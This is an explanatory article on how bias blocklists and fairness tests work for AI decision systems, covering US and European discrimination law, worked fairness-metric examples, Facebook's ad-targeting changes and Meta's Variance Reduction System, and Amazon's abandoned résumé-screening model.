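# Bias blocklists and fairness tests for AI decision systems, and what they cannot show about discrimination

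## Non-discrimination duties and the two kinds of automated check

Employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies use decision systems to help decide whom to hire, lend to, house or investigate. A decision system is software that scores, ranks, selects or rejects people, either on its own or to advise a human. Anti-discrimination law applies to these decisions as it does to human ones. It protects people from being disadvantaged because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Organisations that must comply tend to rely on two automated checks. A bias blocklist lists variables, words or categories that the system may not use as input, learn from or output. A fairness test calculates whether the difference between groups in the system's decisions or errors is within a stated tolerance.

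Suppose a woman applies online for a job, a decision system scores her application, and she is rejected. She suspects that her sex was a factor. Her qualifications can't settle the question, because even an unbiased system rejects some good candidates. If the employer proves that the system never received her sex as an input, that is some evidence against her suspicion, though another detail on the form may have revealed it. Proof that the system approves women and men at the same rate is evidence about women as a group, but hardly about her. How much either fact matters depends on what the law forbids, and it forbids two different things.

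### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a hiring system discriminates directly if it subtracts points from women's applications. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Subtracting points for gaps in employment may be indirect discrimination if women have more gaps and the gaps have little to do with the work.

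The main US statute on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It prohibits both disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, which need not be (*Ricci v. DeStefano*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2009). An employer may plead business necessity only against a claim of disparate impact. A claim of disparate treatment succeeds if the protected characteristic was "a motivating factor", even if legitimate factors also played a part.

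The U.S. Supreme Court brought into employment law the idea that a neutral rule can discriminate, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it required a high-school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor.

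Neither requirement mentioned race, so a blocklist with race on it would have cleared both. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. The U.S. Supreme Court let that finding stand, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high-school training, but it still ruled for the Black employees. As evidence of disparity, the opinion cites census figures for the whole state, where 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, and an unrelated case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests. These were not Duke Power's own applicants, and the opinion sets no numerical threshold. The company lost because it could not justify the requirements. It had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance in these jobs, and white employees who had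 joined before the diploma rule continued to do good work and win promotion.

Later decisions, and an amendment of 1991, turned this reasoning into a three-step argument that Title VII now spells out:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
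3. If the employer manages that, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

A gap in outcomes can therefore support a claim of discrimination but does not settle it. Title VII expressly states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance. In a 2026 report for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains lists other US statutes that cover unjustified effects, including those on housing, credit, age and disability. Most of them use roughly the same framework, though the burdens of proof vary.

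European law makes the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. It allows a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", as the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), puts it. The proportionality test includes whether a less harmful rule would have achieved the same aim, so this is not a separate step.

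The US federal government has retreated from disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), calls such liability unconstitutional and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Justice Department then rescinded its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025 and issued two legal opinions in June 2026, according to *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026). One opposes the disparate-impact guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, and the other denies that the federal credit statute creates such liability at all. The department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressed employers into racial discrimination, because an employer who is liable for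 unequal results will manage results by race. That worry has some force for an employer who looks only at the disparity, but Title VII allows a practice with unequal results if it is justified. Neither opinion repeals any law. The one on employment leaves Title VII unchanged and plaintiffs free to sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) reported in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, and state-law claims survive too, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). *Griggs* still stands, as does a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allows disparate-impact claims over housing. The state laws are less secure than they look, since the executive order also tells the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides them. The Justice Department's memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep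 testing for disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

### Where a blocklist can act

Most blocklists work on input variables. The developer deletes the columns for sex, race and age, and perhaps closely related ones such as first name, before the data reaches the model. If the system learns from text, such as old résumés or managers' reviews, the list can remove names, pronouns and titles from the training text. A list can also filter outputs, for example to keep the word "salesman" out of job advertisements that the system drafts. It can also filter stated reasons, which are the explanations that the system attaches to a score for the applicant or the manager to read.

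Deleting an input changes what the decision can depend on, but filtering the stated reasons changes only the explanation. A model can still penalise age while a filter keeps the word "age" out of the letter, which leaves the applicant worse off because she has lost the evidence. Output filters matter most where the wording itself is unlawful. Title VII, for example, forbids employers to publish job advertisements that indicate a preference based on race or sex. It makes an exception for genuine occupational requirements, which covers sex but not race.

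A blocklist addresses the duty not to discriminate directly. If neither the people nor the software involved had access to an applicant's sex, it is hard to argue that her sex motivated the rejection. A blocklist would have helped in the case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The EEOC alleged that the company's recruiting software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled for $365,000 (Kim and Eisler, 2026, *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*). Software cannot apply such a rule without the applicant's age and sex.

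A blocklist gives incomplete protection even against direct discrimination. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) counts the deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment. A proxy is a permitted input, or combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Under this definition, an employer who uses postcodes because they track race is still engaging in disparate treatment, even if race itself is left out. A blocklist offers very little protection against indirect discrimination, because that duty concerns effects, and proxies that nobody chose on purpose can produce the same effects. The ICO gives the example of a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies in a sector where more women work part-time.

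An employer that applies a blocklist by deleting the protected characteristic everywhere can no longer test for a disparity, a problem that organisations tend to notice late. Chien and colleagues argue that companies which justify this missing data as fairness through blindness mostly make violations harder to detect and prove. It is more sensible to keep the characteristic away from the model and hold it separately for testing. The ICO describes an organisation that does this by collecting the religious beliefs of a sample of job applicants to find out whether its CV-scoring system underrates some applicants.

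### What a fairness test computes

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply, and the system approves some for interview. In Group A, 600 are qualified, and the system approves 540 of them along with 60 unqualified people. In Group B, 400 are qualified, and the system approves 360 of them along with 90 unqualified people. Every commonly used metric can be calculated from these counts.

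| | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (qualified ÷ all) | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% | |
| Qualified, approved | 540 | 360 | |
| Qualified, rejected | 60 | 40 | |
| Unqualified, approved | 60 | 90 | |
| Unqualified, rejected | 340 | 510 | |
| Selection rate (approved ÷ all) | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% | 450 ÷ 1,000 = 45% | Impact ratio 0.75: demographic parity fails |
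| True positive rate (approved ÷ qualified) | 540 ÷ 600 = 90% | 360 ÷ 400 = 90% | Equal |
| False positive rate (approved ÷ unqualified) | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% | 90 ÷ 600 = 15% | Equal: equal error rates pass |
| Qualified share of the approved | 540 ÷ 600 = 90% | 360 ÷ 450 = 80% | Predictive parity fails |
| Qualified share of the rejected | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% | 40 ÷ 550 = 7% | Calibration fails |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Demographic parity means that selection rates are equal across groups. The impact ratio, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio, measures how far a system falls short of parity. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which here is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so this system fails.

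The equal error rates test, also called equalised odds, instead checks whether qualified people have the same chance of approval in every group, and whether unqualified people do too. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the system approves, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it approves. The system passes because every group has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 15%.

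Predictive parity requires that, among the people the system approved, the same share in each group turn out to be qualified. Here the shares are 90% and 80%, so the system fails a second test. Calibration extends this requirement to every score a system can give. A score of 7 out of 10, for example, should correspond to the same frequency of qualified people in both groups. This system gives only two "scores", approve and reject, so calibration requires the qualified share to match between groups among the approved and also among the rejected, and it matches in neither case.

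On the same set of applicants, the system passes one of the three headline tests and fails the other two because the groups' base rates differ. The two failures point in opposite directions. The impact ratio suggests that the system disadvantages Group B. The lower qualified share among Group B's approved applicants could suggest that the system favours Group B, and a lawyer for a rejected member of Group A would probably argue this. That conclusion would be hasty, because both groups face the same error rates and Group B contains fewer qualified people. An organisation that announces a pass therefore tells the public little unless it names the metric.

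A fairness test addresses only the first of the three steps under the duty against indirect discrimination. The table does not show whether the practice is job related or whether an alternative exists. On direct discrimination, the counts do not show why the system rejected anyone. If the rejected woman were one of the 40 qualified people the system turned down in Group B, the counts would be the same even if the system had marked her down for being a woman and let through another woman by mistake.

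They also rely on a definition of "qualified" that they do not test. In practice, the word stands for a target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as a manager's rating after a year. Employers usually have no such record for the people they rejected. Selection rates can be calculated from decisions and group membership alone, which is one reason regulators like them. The other metrics also require the outcome, and error rates require it even for rejected applicants.

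The ICO warns that algorithmic fairness techniques may in some cases contradict UK non-discrimination law and that organisations should not rely on them to comply with it. US employment law provides a clear example of such a conflict. The quickest way to repair the impact ratio in the table is to lower the pass mark for Group B, but Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores, or to adjust test scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

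### From a metric to proof

Chien and colleagues show that a real case involves much else. They compared what investigators had to establish in 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination with what research on fairness metrics supplies. The collection, which is not exhaustive, includes lawsuits, regulators' cases and formal complaints. By May 2025 about half of the actions had settled, and none is listed as ending in a final judgment that a system discriminated, so any account of what would have satisfied a court is partly a guess.

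Investigators have to decide whom to compare. Bains explains that in employment cases they compare the people selected with the people who were qualified and available for the job, not with the population at large. On that basis, the disparity in the table disappears, because the system approves 90% of qualified people in both groups. But this only works if both sides accept the employer's measure of "qualified". Duke Power, for example, could have made its own disparity disappear by counting only people with diplomas as qualified.

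The gap must also be too large to attribute easily to chance. According to Chien and colleagues, courts generally want both statistical significance, commonly at the 95% level, and practical significance. An impact ratio doesn't measure statistical significance. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap between 60% and 45% is nearly seven standard errors, and about two are enough for significance at the 95% level. With 20 people in each group, 12 approvals against 9 give the same ratio of 0.75, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

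After customers complained that the Apple Card gave women worse terms, New York's financial regulator ran regressions that compared applicants while controlling for legitimate credit factors. In 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised customer service and transparency. For each complainant, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as income, indebtedness and missed payments. Those factors are much closer to what a rejected woman wants to know than any group metric is.

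The main dispute, however, is often over which factors count as legitimate. In a case against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, the plaintiffs objected to any use of credit scores, arguing that Black and Hispanic applicants and holders of housing vouchers are more likely to have poor credit histories. A regression that controlled for credit score would have removed part of the disparity they complained of. Their stronger argument, as Chien and colleagues relate it, was that a housing voucher guarantees the landlord's monthly payment, so the score was an improper way to judge voucher holders. That argument is about business justification rather than statistics, and no fairness test would have identified it. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores applicants with vouchers.

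Plaintiffs must show that the practice they challenge caused the disparity, and scholars disagree about how hard this is when the practice involves an algorithm. Chien and colleagues consider it hard for complex systems, partly because one system's score often feeds into another's. Kim and Eisler think it is easier with algorithms than with human managers, because a plaintiff can run the model on a population, split the results by race and apply a standard significance test without knowing how the model works. They contrast this with a failed claim against Walmart, in which thousands of managers had used their own discretion and the plaintiffs could not identify a common practice. Kim and Eisler seem right where the system's output is the decision. But where an employer adds its own filters or a recruiter overrules some of the scores, even an accurate measurement of the model's disparity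 does not establish what caused the disparity in the final decisions.

Computation could help plaintiffs most in the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Many models can reach nearly the same accuracy while producing different disparities, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In the worked example, group B needs only 30 more approvals to bring the impact ratio up to 0.80, and 40 qualified people in that group were rejected. A model that also approved 30 of them would be more accurate and less disparate, but error rates would no longer be equal, because it would approve 97.5% of qualified people in group B and 90% in the other group. Chien and colleagues report that investigators still lack efficient methods for finding such models. In a pending case against the insurer State Farm, the plaintiffs could only ask in their complaint whether an equally valid way of processing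 claims existed.

All of this requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Allstate, another insurer, kept no record of its policyholders' race, so when it settled a discrimination case in 2007, nobody could notify the affected class directly. Investigators often estimate race from surname and neighbourhood using census data, and the errors in those estimates carry over into every ratio they compute. The rejected woman has even less information than they do. Kim and Eisler point out that applicants often do not know that an algorithm screened them, and those who do know see only their own result. They propose that employers, lenders and landlords report outcomes by protected group and that regulators gain the right to audit aggregate results, which would let a plaintiff obtain at least the selection rates in the table.

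## Facebook's removal of advertising categories

US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, as well as in decisions about who gets them. But someone who never sees an ad for a job or a flat, unlike a rejected applicant, has no decision to complain about. Between 2016 and 2019, Facebook (now Meta) responded to this problem mainly by removing categories that advertisers could choose, and then fields that its own software could use. Outside researchers tested the result by buying real ads.

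An ad on Facebook goes through two stages. In targeting, the advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see the ad. In delivery, Facebook decides which of those users see it. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user, usually bidding on the advertisers' behalf. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also considers how relevant it expects each ad to be to the user.

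### From ethnic affinities to Special Ad Audiences

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica showed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook promised a system to catch and review illegal ads. A year later ProPublica found that it could still exclude African Americans, Muslims, mothers of high-school pupils and people interested in wheelchair ramps from housing ads. Interest in wheelchair ramps is an obvious proxy for disability, even though the category doesn't mention it.

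Facebook removed a large number of targeting options in August 2018. AvenueHQ's *Facebook Advertising Changes for US Clients*, a help page for property marketers, puts the number at about 5,000, though it lists the removal with the changes of 2019. Investigators had found that advertisers could also get around the list by using postcodes to exclude areas instead of races, according to a news report on the 2018 removal, *Facebook ad targeting options removal housing racial discrimination*.

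In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target ads by age, gender or postcode. They also could no longer use "multicultural affinity", the new name for ethnic affinity, or any detailed targeting option that appeared to relate to a protected characteristic, as Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes Changes to Housing, Employment, and Credit Ads* reported.

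The settlement also changed a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers or staff, and Facebook finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook agreed that the tool would ignore eight profile fields: age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" and postcode. It named the modified tool Special Ad Audiences. Race is not among the eight fields because Facebook's user database holds no record of it.

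### Neutral targeting and skewed delivery

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested who sees Facebook ads when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, used the same targeting for the ads they compared, and recorded who saw them. Facebook reported viewers' age and gender to advertisers but not their race, so the researchers estimated race with their own method.

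Job ads aimed at the same audience reached very different people. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Housing ads varied less, with some reaching an audience that was over 72% Black and others one that was about 51% Black.

Ali and colleagues traced the skew to two causes, one of which is price. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. Other advertisers probably compete harder for women, so an employer with a small budget loses those auctions without choosing to exclude anyone.

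The other cause is the platform's prediction of who will respond. To isolate it, the researchers made images that would stereotypically interest men or women more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Delivery differed significantly depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have reacted to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

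The study did not measure interest or qualifications, so it cannot show whether more men than women want lumber jobs, and its stated scope is limited to its own ads. Even if more men do want these jobs, a woman who would have applied for one may never see the ad because software predicted that she wouldn't click. Shortening the list of targeting options doesn't prevent this, because the skew arises after the advertiser has chosen from the list. The Justice Department later made the same criticism of the 2019 settlement, according to *Facebook and U.S. sign deal to end discriminatory housing ads*, a 2022 news report.

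### Special Ad Audiences against ordinary lookalikes

The second experiment tested the effect of deleting the profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) used public voter records to build source lists of 10,000 people whose gender they knew. The lists ranged from all women to all men. From each list they created a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, each covering 1% of US users. They then showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine and compared who saw it.

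With a source list of only women, the ordinary tool delivered the ad to an audience that was 96.1% women, compared with 91.2% for the tool that could not use gender. With a list of only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. A balanced source list produced a Lookalike audience that was only about 30% women, so using a list of women raised the share by about 66 percentage points, and deleting the gender field lowered it by about five.

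The results for age were similar. Source lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9 under both tools. For race, the researchers had to use a less direct method, and they say only that Special Ad audiences can skew by race as well. They also ran two job ads to one Special Ad audience balanced by gender and age. Delivery was still skewed, with an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence going mostly to young men and an ad for supermarket jobs going mostly to middle-aged women.

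Sapiezynski and colleagues thought that Facebook had deleted the fields as agreed, and that such results are normal for a system with so many inputs. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or implementing the tool incorrectly.

### How weak clues combine

A simple example shows why deleting the fields changed so little. Suppose a population contains two groups of equal size, and a platform knows 25 yes-or-no facts about each user, such as whether she follows a certain page. Each fact alone predicts a user's group correctly 60% of the time, so its correlation with the group is only 0.2. A reviewer who checked the facts one at a time would probably approve all 25.

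Now let the 25 facts vote. If they are independent of one another within each group, the majority is right whenever at least 13 of them match:

P(correct) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to k = 25, ≈ 0.846

| Facts in the vote | Users placed in the right group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Together, the facts identify the group about 85% of the time, although none looks like a proxy on its own. If ten of them were deleted, a vote among the rest would still be right 79% of the time. Real facts about people overlap, so a real platform needs more of them to reach the same accuracy. But Facebook offered advertisers over 1,000 well-defined attributes, and some of those predict group membership far better than a fact that is right 60% of the time.

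Such a vote suited the lookalike tool's task, which was to find whatever distinguishes the people on the source list from everyone else. If the list contains only women, gender is the main difference, and every feature that carries some information about gender helps with the task, even if nobody intends this. A women-only list is a harsh test, and reconstructing gender would help little with a balanced list. But employers' lists of their own staff are often not balanced. When Sapiezynski and colleagues used a list of Facebook employees, the Special Ad audience skewed heavily towards men aged 25 to 34.

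### Measuring proxy capacity

A blocklist might work better if the people writing it could measure how much each variable reveals about protected characteristics. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to measure a variable's "proxy capacity", the extent to which it lets someone recreate a protected characteristic. The method is intended mainly for lenders that keep lists of permitted and forbidden variables. Sharma works at the lender Upstart but tested the method on synthetic and public data.

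Common measures such as correlation average over the whole population, so they can miss a feature that gives away only some people. Sharma's test looks for the most revealing value or range of values instead. It flags a feature if, anywhere in its range, the share of people who belong to the protected group reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the strength of evidence the user of the test requires, measured as how many times more common the revealing value is among group members than among everyone else. With B set at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a fifth, and 37% for 3%. A flat threshold of 95% would be far too lenient for small groups, since the test would flag a value for the 3% group only if it were about 614 times more common among group members. In one synthetic dataset,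 a range of values in which 78% of people belonged to the group had a correlation of only 0.02 with membership.

Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A second model learns to use each person's other features to calculate a correction that makes the flagged feature less revealing of group membership. It needs data on group membership only during training. On Californian census data, the test flagged very low educational attainment as a proxy for one racial category. Deleting education from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting education with a neural network avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss at the three settings that reduced proxy capacity most.

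The method would not have repaired Special Ad Audiences, because it examines one feature at a time. Each of the 25 facts above is 1.5 times more common in one group than in the other. Even with B set at 3, the threshold for groups of equal size is 75%, and each fact reaches only 60%, so all 25 pass. The adjustment itself depends on the fact that the other features can together reveal group membership. Sharma's stated goal is to keep any single feature from concentrating demographic information "beyond what is already present in the data". Meeting that goal helps a lender who has to defend a particular variable, but a model that receives all the variables can still combine them to infer group membership.

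### The 2022 settlement

On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under that statute. The complaint covered the targeting options, both versions of the lookalike tool, and ad delivery. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had earlier issued a charge of discrimination that cited targeting categories such as "Hijab Fashion", "Hispanic Culture" and "Childfree", as Tech Policy Press reported.

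The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It based the disparate treatment claim on the argument that Meta classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on those classifications. This went further than Sapiezynski and colleagues, who had assumed that Special Ad Audiences ignored the listed fields. Because the case settled, no court decided who was right.

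Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act but trivial for a company of its size. The other terms mattered more. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences, the 2019 remedy, for housing ads by the end of the year, on the ground that the tool was itself discriminatory. The blocklist on targeting options stayed, and Meta agreed not to offer housing advertisers any that describe or relate to protected characteristics. For ad delivery, Meta had to build a system that would reduce the measured difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it, subject to the department's approval and court supervision. The settlement did not specify inputs that the delivery software must ignore.

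### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It described the design in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and reported significant improvements on its own fairness metric in simulations and live tests. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the steps:

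1. The advertiser declares that an ad concerns housing, a job or credit. Meta also checks for such ads itself and refuses to run them undeclared.
2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. It adds up all the ad impressions these people received in that period and calculates each group's share, the eligible ratio. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user.
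3. Once the ad is running, Meta calculates each group's share of the ad's own impressions, the delivery ratio.
4. It takes the absolute difference between the two ratios for each group, adds up the differences and halves the total. This is the variance. If women and men each account for 50% of eligible impressions but receive 60% and 40% of the ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Roughly, one impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio.
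5. For each further chance to show the ad, a machine-learning module decides whether to raise or lower the bid, choosing the adjustment it predicts will reduce the variance. Meta then measures again.

The adjustment works because Meta's auction ranks ads by total value. This is the bid multiplied by the estimated probability that the user will take the desired action, such as a click, plus a score for the ad's quality. If the system predicts that women are less likely to click on an ad, a higher bid can offset the lower probability.

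The module receives the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what Meta knows about the user. It never receives the user's gender or race, but it could hardly shift impressions between groups unless the embedding carried information about group membership. The joint proxies that made the blocklist ineffective therefore probably make the VRS possible too.

Meta needs data on gender and race to measure the variance. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

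### The targets and the reviewer's findings

The settlement measures success by coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within 5% or within 10% over a four-month reporting period. Meta and the department agreed on the targets in January 2023. The consultancy Guidehouse checks them as the independent reviewer, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

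| Housing ads with | Characteristic | Variance within | Target coverage | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| | Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
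| | Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but a variance of 10% is quite permissive. In the example above, women receive 1.2 times their eligible share and men 0.8 times theirs, which gives a ratio of 0.67. That would fail the four-fifths rule if it applied to ads. The limit protects small groups even less. If Black users account for 8% of eligible impressions and none of them sees the ad, the variance can still be 8%. Meta can also meet its target when nearly a fifth of the larger ads exceed 10% on race by any amount.

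Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied, which makes the match weaker evidence. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays, had little ability to check those totals and received no information about costs. Guidehouse tested the method on synthetic data and found that both variance and coverage were sensitive to the probability cutoff for assigning a user to a racial group. It accepted Meta's cutoff of 50% as standard practice. It also found that Meta's calculations left out some impressions, such as those where the user's sex or area was unknown, but too few to change the verdict.

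### What the outside evaluation found

Imana and colleagues examined the terms of the settlement and then tested the system from outside. They first object that the VRS counts impressions instead of people. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a plain-language account of the same research for the advocacy group Upturn, gives an extreme example. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions are evenly split and the system records no variance.

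Coverage also counts every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it has. Suppose Meta runs 92 ads with 1,001 impressions each and eight ads with a million each. If it balanced only the 92 smaller ads, it would reach 92% coverage and meet the 91.7% target for sex, but those ads would account for only about 1% of impressions. The terms would also let Meta level down by cutting the better-served group's exposure without showing the ad to anyone new. If an ad had 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, Meta could remove 200 from the men and report perfect balance. The researchers do not show that Meta exploited either of these gaps in the terms.

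The eligible ratio, which the VRS uses as its baseline, can also be skewed. If women make up half of an ad's eligible audience but received only 40% of that audience's impressions over the past month, the system aims for 40%. It also starts from the audience the advertiser chose, so the baseline includes any skew that the targeting rules did not prevent. Ebadolahi notes that the VRS does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics.

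Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical real-world ads, one with the VRS and one without. The VRS reduced variance, but the ads that used it reached fewer individual people for the same money, so the advertiser paid for the correction and fewer people learned of the opportunity. An alternative that the researchers call budget splitting reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost to the advertiser. The researchers had no access to Meta's internal data, so they could measure the effects on their own ads but not on housing ads across the platform.

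Even with these faults, the VRS seems a better remedy than the 2019 deletions. It acts on delivery, where much of the skew arises, and it produces a number that others can criticise. But neither the coverage figures nor the experiments measured whether it improved anyone's chance of finding a home.

### The end of the settlement's term

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, last updated in November 2025, has no entry ending the term early or extending it. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest dated October 2024 and revised that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so the page has no findings for the final 22 months of oversight.

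It is unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS running since June. Unless the court extended the term, the settlement no longer requires the company to meet the coverage targets or pay for a reviewer. It never required either for job and credit ads, because Meta extended the system to those voluntarily. The older blocklist may last longer. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, an undated page of developer documentation, housing, job and financial ads generally have a fixed age range of 18 to 65 and over, include all genders, and cannot use lookalike audiences.

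The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact makes another government lawsuit over unequal delivery unlikely, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Without the reviewer's reports, they would probably have to begin as Ali and colleagues did, by buying ads and estimating the race of the people who saw them.

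## Résumé screening with names and gendered words removed

Facebook could hide gender from its lookalike tool by dropping one profile field. A résumé is mostly free text, so an employer that wants to hide an applicant's sex or race from a decision system has to choose which words to remove.

### Amazon's abandoned model

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The main account comes from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

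Those résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not gender-neutral when it rated candidates for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Common programming skills counted for little. Verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", counted in a candidate's favour.

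Engineers edited the models to treat the known terms as neutral. Dastin's sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. A verb such as "executed" could remain a clue to gender, because hardly anyone listing gendered words would think to include it. The engineers would also have had to check combinations of terms, because weak clues add up, as they did in Facebook's audiences.

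Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's account gives no measurement of the disparity before or after the edits, so it can't show how much the edits helped.

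### Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, made that before-and-after measurement for a related task: predicting a person's occupation from an online biography, which recruiters do when they look for candidates online. They collected 397,340 biographies of people in 28 occupations. The first sentence of each biography named the person's occupation, and the pronouns indicated the person's gender. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence, then did so again after deleting the person's first name and the words he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms.

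*Bias in Bios* compared the true positive rates of women and men in each occupation. With names and gendered words left in, the simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have seen a pool even more male than the profession.

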